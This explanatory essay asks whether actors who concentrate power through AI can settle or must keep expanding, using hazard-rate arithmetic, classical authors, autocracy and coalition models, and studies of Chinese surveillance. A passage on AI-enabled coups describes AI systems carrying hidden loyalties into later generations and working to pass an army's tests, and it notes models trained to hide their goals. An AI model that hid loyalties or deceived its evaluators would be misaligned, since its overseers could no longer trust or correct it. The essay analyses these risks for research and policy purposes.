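# Whether AI-enabled power concentration stabilises or requires continued expansion

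## What it means for concentrated power to settle or to need expansion

AI-enabled power concentration is the prospect that one actor, or a small group, will use artificial intelligence to gain control over decisions that many others could previously block or reverse. The actor could be a ruler, a state or a company. People who study this mostly ask how it might happen and how to prevent it. Another question is whether the actor could then secure its position and stop, or would have to keep extending its control to avoid losing what it holds.

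No one has yet gained extreme power through AI. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%. Concentration today is most visible in the inputs to AI. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, said in November 2026 that five technology companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*. Owning that much of one important input is still far from controlling everyone else's decisions.

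In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. Their extreme case has three parts: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition is sensible for deciding which risks to worry about, but less useful for asking whether concentrated power lasts, because it excludes a regime that seized everything and fell eight years later. Without the third part, power concentration means only the gain in control, and how long that gain lasts can be investigated separately.

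### How AI could concentrate power

A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to take part or at least stand aside. If armed forces use AI systems to do their fighting, whoever controls those systems needs far fewer people. 80,000 Hours describes several ways to gain that control: an official could have the systems trained to obey him over the law, an insider could build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker could hack them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch.

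An elected leader can take office lawfully and then remove the checks on his power one at a time. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote a report on AI-enabled coups, treats this as a separate threat from a military coup in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025). Stead and Hobbs describe the mechanism as privileged access to the AI systems inside government administration, law enforcement and the channels through which people get their information. A leader with that access might overwhelm the institutions meant to restrain him.

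A state could also outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the premise that once AI can do all human work, a country can turn its output into more labour, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. Its growth rate is kY, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast, and any initial lead widens by itself. But if the leader has less than half of world output, the other countries could trade as a bloc and outgrow it. They could also erode its lead by copying its technology. The paper tentatively concludes that the leading AI country likely could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

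A company might do something similar, which Forethought considers "strikingly plausible", though less likely than a country doing it. A company might also gain dominance more quietly, by owning computing power and AI services that governments cannot do without, and then dictating terms. The Tribune's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned of a milder version, in which a few AI companies capture a disproportionate share of the technology's financial gains.

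Opinions differ on which route deserves most attention. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that rest on a company's leader come to only about 8%, mainly because the company's home government is well placed to notice the threat and strong enough to end it.

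None of these routes leads directly to total control. 80,000 Hours points out that even the most powerful government today doesn't make all the important decisions, so whoever seizes one institution may still have a long way to go. A general who has taken the capital still has neighbours with armies, and a dominant company still has competitors and is subject to a government. The dispute is over whether they can safely leave those other powers in place.

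### Four directions of expansion

An actor consolidates power when it makes its existing hold more secure without controlling more, and expands when it increases what it controls. A ruler who replaces unreliable policemen with reliable machines consolidates. If he then puts those machines into every home and workplace, he expands, even though his territory is the same.

Besides taking territory, an actor can expand by deepening its control over people's lives at home, controlling more of the technology, or acquiring more resources, such as energy, minerals, chips and perhaps one day those of space. Forethought observes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would dominate economically without taking any of its neighbours' land.

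The directions of expansion can affect one another. To stop its technology from spreading, a government would have to forbid its own companies many profitable sales, so keeping a technological lead may require deeper control at home. Control may also expand in one direction while shrinking in another. 80,000 Hours considers, but does not find particularly compelling, the argument that rulers who were certain to remain in power forever would have no rational motive to restrict speech or torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. If the argument holds for some ruler, he might relax control at home while still seeking resources abroad, and it would be misleading to say simply that he had settled or that he had not.

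### The hazard-rate test

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an actor still in power loses it. An actor needs to expand if its hazard rate would be much higher if it kept its control at the present extent than if it extended that control. If staying at the present extent is at least as safe, the actor does not need to expand, even if its leaders say it does.

Small differences in the hazard rate matter a great deal over time. If the rate h is constant, the share of regimes that survive t years is e^(−ht). At 2% a year, about 37% survive 50 years and about two in a billion survive a thousand. At 0.1% a year, about 95% survive 50 years and about 37% survive a thousand. Under any constant rate above zero, every regime eventually falls, so a regime has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if its rate keeps falling. If the rate started at 2% and halved every ten years, about three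 quarters of regimes would never fall, which is roughly what people who write about lock-in have in mind.

Expansion also tends to be dangerous while it is under way, which complicates the comparison with staying put. In an invented example, an actor that stays put faces a 2% annual risk of losing power, while one that expands faces 10% a year for five years and 0.5% a year after that. After ten years the cautious actor has an 82% chance of still being in power, against 59% for the expander. After fifty years the expander is ahead, 48% to 37%, having overtaken the cautious actor at just under 32 years. On these numbers, an ageing dictator who cares only about his own lifetime should stay put, while an institution that expects to last for centuries should expand. This weakens the hope that AI will make rulers content with what they have. 80,000 Hours notes that AI might preserve a dictator's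 values in a government that outlives him, and that longer horizon would make the early risks of expansion easier to justify.

With the two rates in hand it is easier to keep apart four outcomes that discussions of the subject often run together.

| Outcome | Hazard rate if control stays frozen | Hazard rate if the actor extends control | What the actor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It settles | Low | No better, perhaps worse | Stops |
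| It must expand to survive | High | Clearly lower | Extends control or falls |
| It expands by choice | Low | No better, perhaps worse | Extends control anyway |
| It loses power either way | High | High | Either; it makes little difference |

An actor that must expand looks the same from outside as one that wants to, since both conquer and both will probably say they had no choice. A record of constant expansion is therefore weak evidence that expansion was necessary. Collapse after expansion stops is not much stronger evidence, because the actor might have collapsed anyway or might have stopped because it was already failing.

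Nobody can measure either rate for an actor with extreme AI-enabled power because there has never been one, so all the evidence is indirect. Historians can trace how empires and dictatorships grew and ended, and political scientists can count coups, wars and years in office, but every ruler in those records depended on human soldiers and workers, which AI might change. Researchers can measure how quickly AI developers catch up with one another and how today's systems respond to orders, but the systems that would matter most do not exist yet. Formal models can show what follows from a set of assumptions. There are also estimates like those of nonplus, who openly says that they combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also based on gut feeling.

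### Two old versions of the dispute

The claim that power must keep expanding is much older than AI. In 415 BCE the Athenians, who ruled an empire of subject cities around the Aegean, debated whether to send a fleet to conquer Sicily. The general Nicias opposed it. His rival Alcibiades replied, according to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation), that "we cannot fix the exact point at which our empire shall stop".

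Alcibiades gives several reasons for Athens to keep expanding. Athens won its empire by helping whoever asked, he says, and if it began to pick and choose, it would make few new conquests and endanger the old ones. Nor would a quiet Athens be left in peace, because people often strike a superior power before it attacks them. He warns that if the Athenians stop ruling others, they risk being ruled themselves. He also argues that inaction will wear the city out and its skills will decay, while each new struggle will add to its experience.

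Alcibiades' famous line gives Athens a reason to keep its empire, but he needs a reason to enlarge it. This is clearer in another English version, Perseids' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, where Athens must plot against some cities and not let go of others because it is dangerous not to hold an empire at all. The step from keeping an empire to enlarging it rests on his other claims, about allies, frightened rivals and decay. These are empirical claims that could be true of one empire and false of another.

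Alcibiades also has to show that expansion is safe, and he treats this too casually. He says the navy will let the Athenians stay in Sicily if they succeed and come home if they do not. By 413 BCE Athens had lost the whole expedition, and in 404 it surrendered to Sparta. Staying home might not have saved the empire, but the hazard rate of expanding was plainly far higher than he told the assembly. He also had personal reasons for wanting the expansion he described as necessary. Thucydides says that he wanted to thwart Nicias, longed for a command in which he hoped to take Sicily and Carthage, and expected to become richer.

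Niccolò Machiavelli, a former official of the Florentine republic, treats the question more carefully in *Discourses on the First Ten Books of Titus Livius* (1531). In the sixth chapter of the first book, he asks whether Rome could have had a government that settled the quarrels between the common people and the senate. He answers that Rome could have had domestic peace, but only by giving up its empire.

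Sparta and Venice were built to last. Sparta kept its population small, shut out foreigners and let a king and a small senate govern. Venice closed its ruling class to newcomers and did not use the common people in war. Rome instead armed its commons and let their numbers grow, which gave it the strength to conquer but also endless occasions for disorder. Machiavelli thinks a founder has to choose between a people numerous and warlike enough to win an empire, who cannot be governed at pleasure, and a people small and docile enough to govern easily, who cannot keep what they conquer. He argues that expansion ruins states of the Spartan type. Sparta subjugated nearly all of Greece and then fell apart after Thebes revolted, and Venice lost its Italian mainland in a single battle.

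Machiavelli first makes a good case for settling. Others attack a republic, he argues, either because they want to master it or because they fear it will master them. A state with strong defences, no record of ambition and laws that forbid it to expand gives them neither reason. If such a balance could hold, he writes, it would be the true form of political life.

Machiavelli does not believe that a state built not to expand can last. Human affairs always change, and necessity may eventually force such a state to grow, which would destroy its foundations. If it never faced war, ease would make it soft and divided. He therefore prefers Rome's model. He argues that a founder cannot rule out the state being forced to grow, and so should build one that would survive it. This differs from Alcibiades's claim because it does not imply that a state must grow every year or die.

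By Machiavelli's own account, the quarrels he recommends tolerating destroyed Roman freedom in the time of the Gracchi, the reforming tribunes of the second century BCE. The Roman state kept growing while the republic died, so whether expansion worked depends on whether one counts the survival of the state or of the people who governed it. Venice, a state built to last, also did better than he allows. It overreached and was defeated, but it recovered most of its mainland territory within a few years. It then pulled back and settled, keeping its closed constitution until 1797, some 270 years after his death.

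AI bears on the choice that Machiavelli thought unavoidable. Rome had to arm its people in order to expand, and armed people could make demands. An automated army of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, trained to follow orders with total loyalty, would let a ruler conquer without arming anyone who might turn on him. The neighbours would have as much reason for fear as before, and probably more. The danger from the ruler's own side would shrink, by an amount that depends on what he had needed other people for.

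## Rulers, their supporters and automated enforcers

Every ruler has depended on other people to guard him, arrest his opponents, collect taxes and keep files, and any of them can quit or start serving someone else. A ruler's ruling coalition is the group whose support he needs to stay in power, which may be a dozen generals or half an electorate. Whether he needs conquests to keep them content depends on what he must give them and how easily they could remove him.

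### The price of loyalty

The best-known account of what rulers owe their supporters is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, S, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020) defines the winning coalition, W, as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to remain in power. The theory uses the sizes of these two groups to explain, in general terms, what kinds of policy rulers pursue (Hanson and Gallagher, *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, 2012).

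Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a leader who can spend a fixed budget on things that help everybody or hand it to the people with political influence. A billion dollars comes to $10 million each for a hundred generals but only $100 each for ten million voters, who would probably get more out of clean water or honest courts. So leaders with small coalitions buy loyalty with money and offices, and neglect everyone else.

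Bueno de Mesquita uses Leopold II of Belgium as one example because Leopold ruled two states at once. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament and a growing electorate. In the Congo, which he held as private property, the same man needed little more than the Force Publique, the armed force that extracted rubber and ivory for him, and he presided over forced labour and mass killing. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a similar premise behind the models they review, that dictators want the same things as democrats, such as political survival, but face far fewer constraints. If that is right, a leader who comes to need fewer people because of AI may behave very differently without any change of character.

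Supporters also stay loyal out of fear that a new ruler would exclude them. A challenger will promise them a great deal to change sides, but once in power he can pick his coalition from the whole selectorate. The larger the selectorate, the greater the risk of exclusion, and the less the incumbent has to give supporters to keep them loyal.

A stripped-down calculation, which leaves out public goods, shows how much less. Let the ruler collect revenue R each year and pay each of his W supporters an amount x. A challenger can offer them everything in his first year, which is R/W each. After that he chooses a permanent coalition from the selectorate, so a defector has a W/S chance of a place in it, at the same pay x. If people value next year's income at δ times this year's, supporters stay loyal as long as

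x / (1 − δ) ≥ R/W + (δ / (1 − δ)) × (W/S) × x.

Rearranging this gives the share of revenue the ruler must hand over, Wx/R = (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S). With δ at 0.9, he pays about 10% of revenue if he needs the support of one in a hundred members of the selectorate, 18% if he needs half, and 53% if he needs nine in ten.

Suppose that AI enforcers, meaning AI systems that do the military, police or administrative work a ruler once needed people for, replace all but ten of a thousand indispensable officers. On this formula, the ruler's total bill hardly changes, because the challenger can now divide the same treasury among ten people instead of a thousand, so each of the ten costs a hundred times as much. The ruler can stop paying only when no human being's defection could bring him down. Going from a few indispensable people to none therefore matters much more to him than going from many to a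 few.

The formula also gives some reason to doubt that supporters force rulers to expand. The price of loyalty is a share of revenue, so when conquest doubles the revenue, it also doubles what a challenger can promise and what the ruler must pay to match it. Conquest leaves him richer but no safer, which would make it a choice rather than a necessity. Real supporters may be less patient than the formula assumes when their income falls, and a ruler who has promised land he doesn't possess may have to take it from someone. AI enforcers would remove that pressure, since they don't need to be rewarded with land.

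### How a ruler outgrows his allies

Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), separates two problems that every dictator faces: controlling the population and sharing power with his allies. In his data, far more dictators lose office to their allies than to popular uprisings, although popular accounts of dictatorship are mostly about uprisings.

He counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths, elections, votes by ruling bodies and hereditary successions. He could clearly establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders from the government, the inner circle or the security forces removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16.

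If anything, these figures understate how much rulers depend on their enforcers. Svolik's example of a popular uprising is the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in 1989, but the crowds could bring him down only because the army stopped using force against them. Ceaușescu ordered the security forces to disperse the crowds in Bucharest, protests spread across the country, and the army then refused to continue. Three days later he was a prisoner.

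However, these figures show only how rulers fell, not how likely a ruler was to fall in a given year (the hazard rate). For example, a ruler with a 3% annual risk of forcible removal has about a 22% chance of lasting fifty years. If insiders accounted for two thirds of that risk and AI enforcers eliminated their share without changing anything else, his annual risk would fall to 1% and his chance of lasting fifty years would rise to 61%. That is still well short of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very likely to last for a very long time. The calculation also assumes that other dangers stay the same, which is doubtful because neighbouring states may react when he automates his army.

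Some rulers have escaped the control of their insiders without any AI. Svolik first modelled how they do it in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). In the model, a dictator begins as first among equals. His allies hold him in check by threatening a coup, because no court can enforce his agreement to share power. He tries to take a little more power, perhaps by putting his own man in charge of a garrison. The allies see only part of what he is doing, and a coup might fail and cost them their lives, so they may let a small encroachment pass. Each successful encroachment makes a later coup less likely to work. After enough of them, the allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

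Svolik calls the situation before that point contested autocracy and the one after it established autocracy. He expects few rulers to get from the first to the second. If it takes five encroachments, and each carries a 30% risk of provoking a coup that removes the ruler, the ruler has about a 17% chance of surviving all five. Stalin and Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century, both became established autocrats. Long reigns like theirs are not independent proof that monopolising power is safe, because rulers who were overthrown while attempting it are not counted among established autocrats.

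Established autocrats eventually lose power, but usually to something other than their allies. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Saddam's case in particular counts against the idea that a ruler who feels safe at home will leave his neighbours alone. He had been president for over a decade when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. He stayed in power even after a coalition drove his army out, until the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. Nothing in Svolik's model implies that he needed Kuwait to control his inner circle, but his inner circle could not stop him from invading or punish him when he lost.

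### Where purges stop

In Svolik's account, one man rises above a group of allies. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin ask more generally where the purging ends if any sufficiently powerful group can get rid of the others and nobody can make a binding promise. Gehlbach and his co-authors, including Sonin, give a compact version of the model.

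In a model of a ruling group, each member has a number that represents his power. Each wants as much as possible of a fixed prize, which the survivors will divide in proportion to their power. Any subgroup can eliminate the rest if its combined power is greater than theirs. Members hold back because their partners could turn on them once the others are gone.

Two members can never trust each other unless they are exactly equal in power, because the stronger one will remove the weaker and take everything. In a group of three with powers 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker members together could remove the strongest. But the weakest won't agree to it, because his partner would then remove him. The same reasoning rules out every other pair, and no single member can overpower the other two. So all three stay. They have no constitution or boss, and only fear of what would follow a purge holds them together.

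If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, he is the strongest, but the other three have 12 between them. They also know that once he is gone they will be back at 3, 4 and 5, where none of them can safely move against another, so they remove him and stop there. He can't save himself by recruiting two of them against the third, because he is stronger than any two of them combined and they know he would remove them afterwards.

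Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin suggest that this resembles what happened to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, whom the other Soviet leaders arrested and shot in 1953. Gehlbach and colleagues add that if a fifth member with a power of 20 joins the group, the group of five is stable, because the other four could defeat him only by forming a coalition in which the member with a power of 10 would be eliminated next. The fifth member represents Stalin. Beria was safe from his colleagues while Stalin lived, and Stalin's death doomed him even though his own power had not changed.

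AI would disturb these arrangements by changing the members' relative power. Members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 share rule, but if AI raised the strongest from 5 to 8, he would outweigh the other two, who have 7 between them, so he would remove them both and rule alone. The same three economists raise the possibility of such a change in the title of another paper, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), a junta being a small group of officers who share power.

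The change is abrupt. With a power of 6, or even 6.9, the strongest member still can't move against the others, but just past 7 he takes everything. If AI doubles everyone's power, to 6, 8 and 10, nothing changes, because only the proportions matter. It is therefore hard to judge whether a regime's coalition will hold from how much AI the regime has, without knowing who within it commands that AI.

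A member of a ruling group can also lose by gaining power. In the group of four, if the others' power is fixed at 3, 4 and 5, the fourth member loses everything when his is between 5 and 12. Above 12, he rules alone. A minister who openly builds up a robot police force may spend some time in the losing range, where he frightens his colleagues but cannot yet beat them.

The model is crude. It assumes that members know exactly how strong everyone is, though real conspirators often misjudge this, and that victims do no damage while being purged. It also treats a group's power as the sum of its members' power, although generals who can't meet without the ruler hearing of it may be much weaker than their combined forces suggest. But the model explains how a purge can end for reasons other than exhaustion or mercy, and it gives a fairly precise meaning to the claim that AI could let one person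 do without everyone else.

### What automated enforcers change

That claim is central to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. These abilities far exceed those of the systems that existed when they wrote. They expect pressure on developers and governments to make AI systems obey the law, but they worry that leaders will have strong reasons, and often the formal authority, to demand something else.

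In the most straightforward case, an institution openly replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to its leader. Forethought describes a country that buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers as it rushes to match a rival. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that many human soldiers would have refused.

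AI systems might also have secret loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the person most likely to arrange this. That person could instruct AI systems that already do the company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. An army might eventually buy one of these later systems and put it into its weapons. The army's tests might come too late, since the systems could by then be working hard to pass them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to discover.

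Or a few people might have far better AI than everyone else. A leader with exclusive access to the strongest systems could use them to plan a takeover, hack the military's machines or design new weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm. The leader might not need to defeat the whole army, since Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the forces from intervening.

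In Svolik's terms, each of these would help a ruler overcome a different obstacle. Machines loyal to him take away his allies' means of staging a coup, secret loyalties make his encroachments harder to see, and exclusive access may let him skip most of the steps. If every step carries a 30% risk of failure, regardless of its size, cutting the number of steps from five to one raises his chance of becoming an established autocrat from 17% to 70%.

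AI enforcers would also spare rulers the danger of relying on soldiers. A dictator who uses soldiers to repress the population makes them powerful enough to demand concessions or overthrow him, as several models in the review by Gehlbach and colleagues show. If the machines are loyal, which is a separate technical question, he can repress the population as much as he wants without creating a new group to fear.

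Automation might end the need for purges in the long run, because a ruler whom no human can threaten doesn't have to keep removing humans from high office to protect himself. Before he gets there, however, automation gives him both the means and the motive to purge faster, and Forethought expects that a coup leader could go on to replace even his closest allies. The junta with powers of 3, 4 and 5 could have lasted indefinitely, but once AI raises the 5 to 8, the strongest member has more power than the other two combined and can remove them both.

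The ruler's allies can foresee this too. If they expect the new security force to make them dispensable, their best chance of stopping it is to act while he still needs their troops. He could promise to keep them on, but nothing would bind him to that promise once he no longer needed them. This commitment problem can set off a coup even against a ruler who had no plans to betray anybody. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that the councils and parties through which dictators share power depend on the allies' ability to rebel. A seat on the ruling council would therefore give allies little protection once they lost that ability.

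The hazard rate probably rises above its usual level while the ruler is replacing his supporters, then falls well below it once he has finished. Replacing them doesn't extend his control to a new territory or industry, so it counts as consolidation. The transition might never happen. If several commanders acquire AI forces at about the same pace, the numbers stay near 6, 8 and 10 and the old balance survives. If governments enforced Forethought's proposal that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, the result would be much the same.

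A company's leader also depends on supporters. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees supported him, but they could have used the same leverage against him. They had that leverage because the company was worth little without them, which would no longer be true if AI systems did the research.

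### Chip makers, operators and engineers

A ruler with an army of machines still depends on the people who make and run the machines. Engineers train the models and can alter them. Operators keep the data centres powered and cooled, and can switch them off. Other companies make the chips, mostly in other countries. On this objection, AI changes which supporters a ruler needs but doesn't free him from needing them.

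In the junta example, the strongest member rose from 5 to 8 with the help of AI. Suppose that 2 of those 8 units come from systems that a chief engineer can turn off or redirect. The ruler then needs the engineer's support to purge his colleagues, because he has only 6 units of his own against their combined 7. But if the engineer helps with the purge, he will be left alone with a ruler three times as strong as he is. He would do better to join the other two members. Together they have 9 units, enough to remove the ruler, and none of the three could then overpower the other two.

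When only a handful of people can bring a ruler down, each of them can ask for an enormous amount of money in return for their loyalty.

But some of these new dependencies are more urgent than others. An engineer with access to the command system, or an operator who controls the power supply, could disarm the ruler in an afternoon, much as a palace guard could. A chip maker couldn't stage a coup this way, because chips already in the ruler's data centres would keep working after it stopped selling to him. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and he could get no replacements, he would still have 59% after five years and 35% after ten. He would fall behind rivals who were buying newer chips, which may be a serious problem in itself.

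Suppliers are also less likely to want to rule than generals, who may want to be president. A foreign chip maker wants to sell chips and probably has no interest in governing its customer's country, though its own government may use the trade as leverage. A ruler can depend on foreign suppliers for a long time if both sides keep gaining from the sales, as most governments already do with imported weapons.

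The usual reply to the objection is that the ruler could automate these people's work too. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, companies may replace their human researchers, perhaps leaving only a few senior leaders with access to the most capable systems. Physical work would be harder to automate. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with large-scale production, but it adds that robots able to match people at all tasks would still require significant progress. If the engineers and operators already work for the ruler, replacing them would be further consolidation. He would have to choose the order carefully, because an engineer who sees that he is training his own successor has the same reason to act early as the generals did.

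Many governments won't own the machines that enforce their rule. If five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, as Türk says, a ruler might be renting his automated enforcers from a company that could cancel the contract. He could make himself safer by nationalising the data centres, but that would mean expanding his control.

The pressure to expand is stronger further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which relies on its own specialised suppliers. A ruler who wanted a secure supply of chips might build a complete industry at home or try to seize the one abroad. Seizure seems less likely to work. An invader could easily wreck the factories or find that the people who know how to run them have left. Even an intact plant would need machines, parts and chemicals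 from countries that now had good reason to cut him off. To secure those supplies he would have to seize still more, much as Alcibiades told the Athenians that they had to keep expanding their empire to hold it.

Securing supplies, however, stops being a reason to expand once a ruler controls an industrial base that can build and repair its own chips, robots and power stations without outside help. He may be able to reach that point without conquest, by buying, stockpiling and building. A continental power with its own minerals and energy might find nearly everything it needs within its borders. A small state would have to either rely on foreigners or control much more than it does now. A company would be in much the same position, since even Google, which designs its own AI chips, relies on other firms to manufacture them.

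## Surveillance, repression and rule without taxpayers

A ruler with obedient machines and a secure chip supply still governs millions of people, many of whom may want him gone. He can extend his control by watching them more closely or punishing more of what they do, and he may eventually have enough control to stop extending it. According to an old argument, he never reaches that point, because the more people fear him, the less he knows about them.

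### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book, the economist Ronald Wintrobe points out that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his people really adore him. Frightened people hide their discontent, so a dictator who frightens them more learns less about how safe he is. Wintrobe concludes that dictators have more to fear the more powerful they become. If a dictator responds to that fear with more repression, he will know even less and will have to keep tightening control.

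Romania's Ceaușescu seems to have had no idea how unpopular he was. A few days before his death, he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd his officials had hastily assembled, in a square where tens of thousands had cheered him in 1968. This time people jeered, and film of the event shows his shock.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, built a model to check whether Wintrobe's conclusion follows. In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. If he is popular, people cheer. If he is unpopular, they cheer anyway with probability q, which is higher in more repressive regimes. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising is expensive, though less so for a more repressive regime, and it always keeps him in power. If he doesn't mobilise, the opposition may challenge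 him, and it wins if he is unpopular. When p is the chance that he was popular to begin with, the chance that a ruler who hears cheering really is popular is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose that p is 40%, and that the opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular. In a mild regime, where q is 10%, a ruler who is cheered is 87% likely to be popular, so the opposition does not challenge him. In a harsher regime, where q is 50%, the figure falls to 57%, and the opposition will challenge him unless he mobilises. If mobilising would take away half of what his office is worth to him, he will not mobilise when he is cheered, and 43% of the time he will be unpopular and lose. In a very harsh regime, where q is 90%, he learns almost nothing from cheering. But if mobilising would take away only a tenth of what his office is worth, he mobilises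 every time and survives.

So the danger is greatest at middling levels of repression, and a ruler who gets past them is safe, though poorly informed. If the model is right, Wintrobe's spiral eventually stops. The model's weak point is its assumption that mobilising always works. Mobilising failed for Ceaușescu, whose army stopped obeying him, but the assumption would be more plausible for a ruler with reliable AI enforcers.

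AI might also weaken the dilemma by helping the ruler learn what people think. If he alone knew that he was unpopular, he could mobilise only when he needed to, instead of constantly frightening everybody. But he might not become milder. Gehlbach and colleagues consider a ruler who can hold partly rigged elections, which can persuade the opposition that he is popular. If building a repressive apparatus is moderately difficult, he may choose more repression than he would without elections, because he can now get away with it. If building it is easy, he generally chooses no more repression than he would without elections, and sometimes less.

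The model covers a single confrontation, but some risks to a ruler may build up over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how repression makes a dictator safer today but gives him more to lose if he falls later. He therefore promotes loyal people over competent ones and makes worse decisions. The paper's examples of disastrous decisions include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. If such decisions do come about this way, a ruler who uses repression to secure himself at home could later be led by it into a ruinous war.

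### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China offers the best evidence on how digital control develops. Deng, Demes and Chen regard growing suppression of civil rights and intensifying mass surveillance as the most significant change in Chinese politics and society between late 2012 and 2020 (*Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*). The state deepened its control over this period, but this doesn't show that it had to.

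Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether unrest leads security agencies to buy facial-recognition technology and whether the purchases reduce unrest. They matched 9,267 news-based records of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, by prefecture, with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial-recognition firms. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

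When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much observations typically vary), security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. So the economists also looked only at the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm may keep people off the streets, but it probably has no other effect on how much AI the police buy. This method gave a higher estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

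Places with more unrest buy more of the technology, which makes it harder to find out whether it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much protest-friendly weather increased protests in places that already owned different amounts of AI. Where security agencies owned one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

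There is good evidence that unrest causes purchases, but the evidence that purchases reduce unrest is weaker, because the amount of AI a police force owns isn't random like the weather. Forces that bought a lot of it might also have recruited more informers, for instance. The economists found that past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders didn't explain the result. They also say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

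If both findings hold, the process tends to slow down by itself. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI reduces unrest, and the police then have less reason to buy more. Purchases did jump in the quarter after unrest and then fall back towards normal. But the contracts also helped the surveillance industry grow. Within two years of winning their first politically motivated contract, firms had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies with better surveillance to sell may persuade police forces to buy it even when there is little unrest.

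### From welfare to arrests

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance may hurt people other than the opponents it identifies. A government that can't tell its committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to keep the dissatisfied happy with pensions, clinics and help for farmers. Once it can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper, and everyone else may lose those benefits.

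Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the gradual introduction of a police surveillance system called the Golden Shield. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels and stations and to internet monitoring. If a blacklisted person booked a train to Beijing to complain to the authorities, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, which pilot counties completed in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared how much outcomes changed in counties that had the system with how much they changed over the same period in counties that didn't (a difference-in-differences design).

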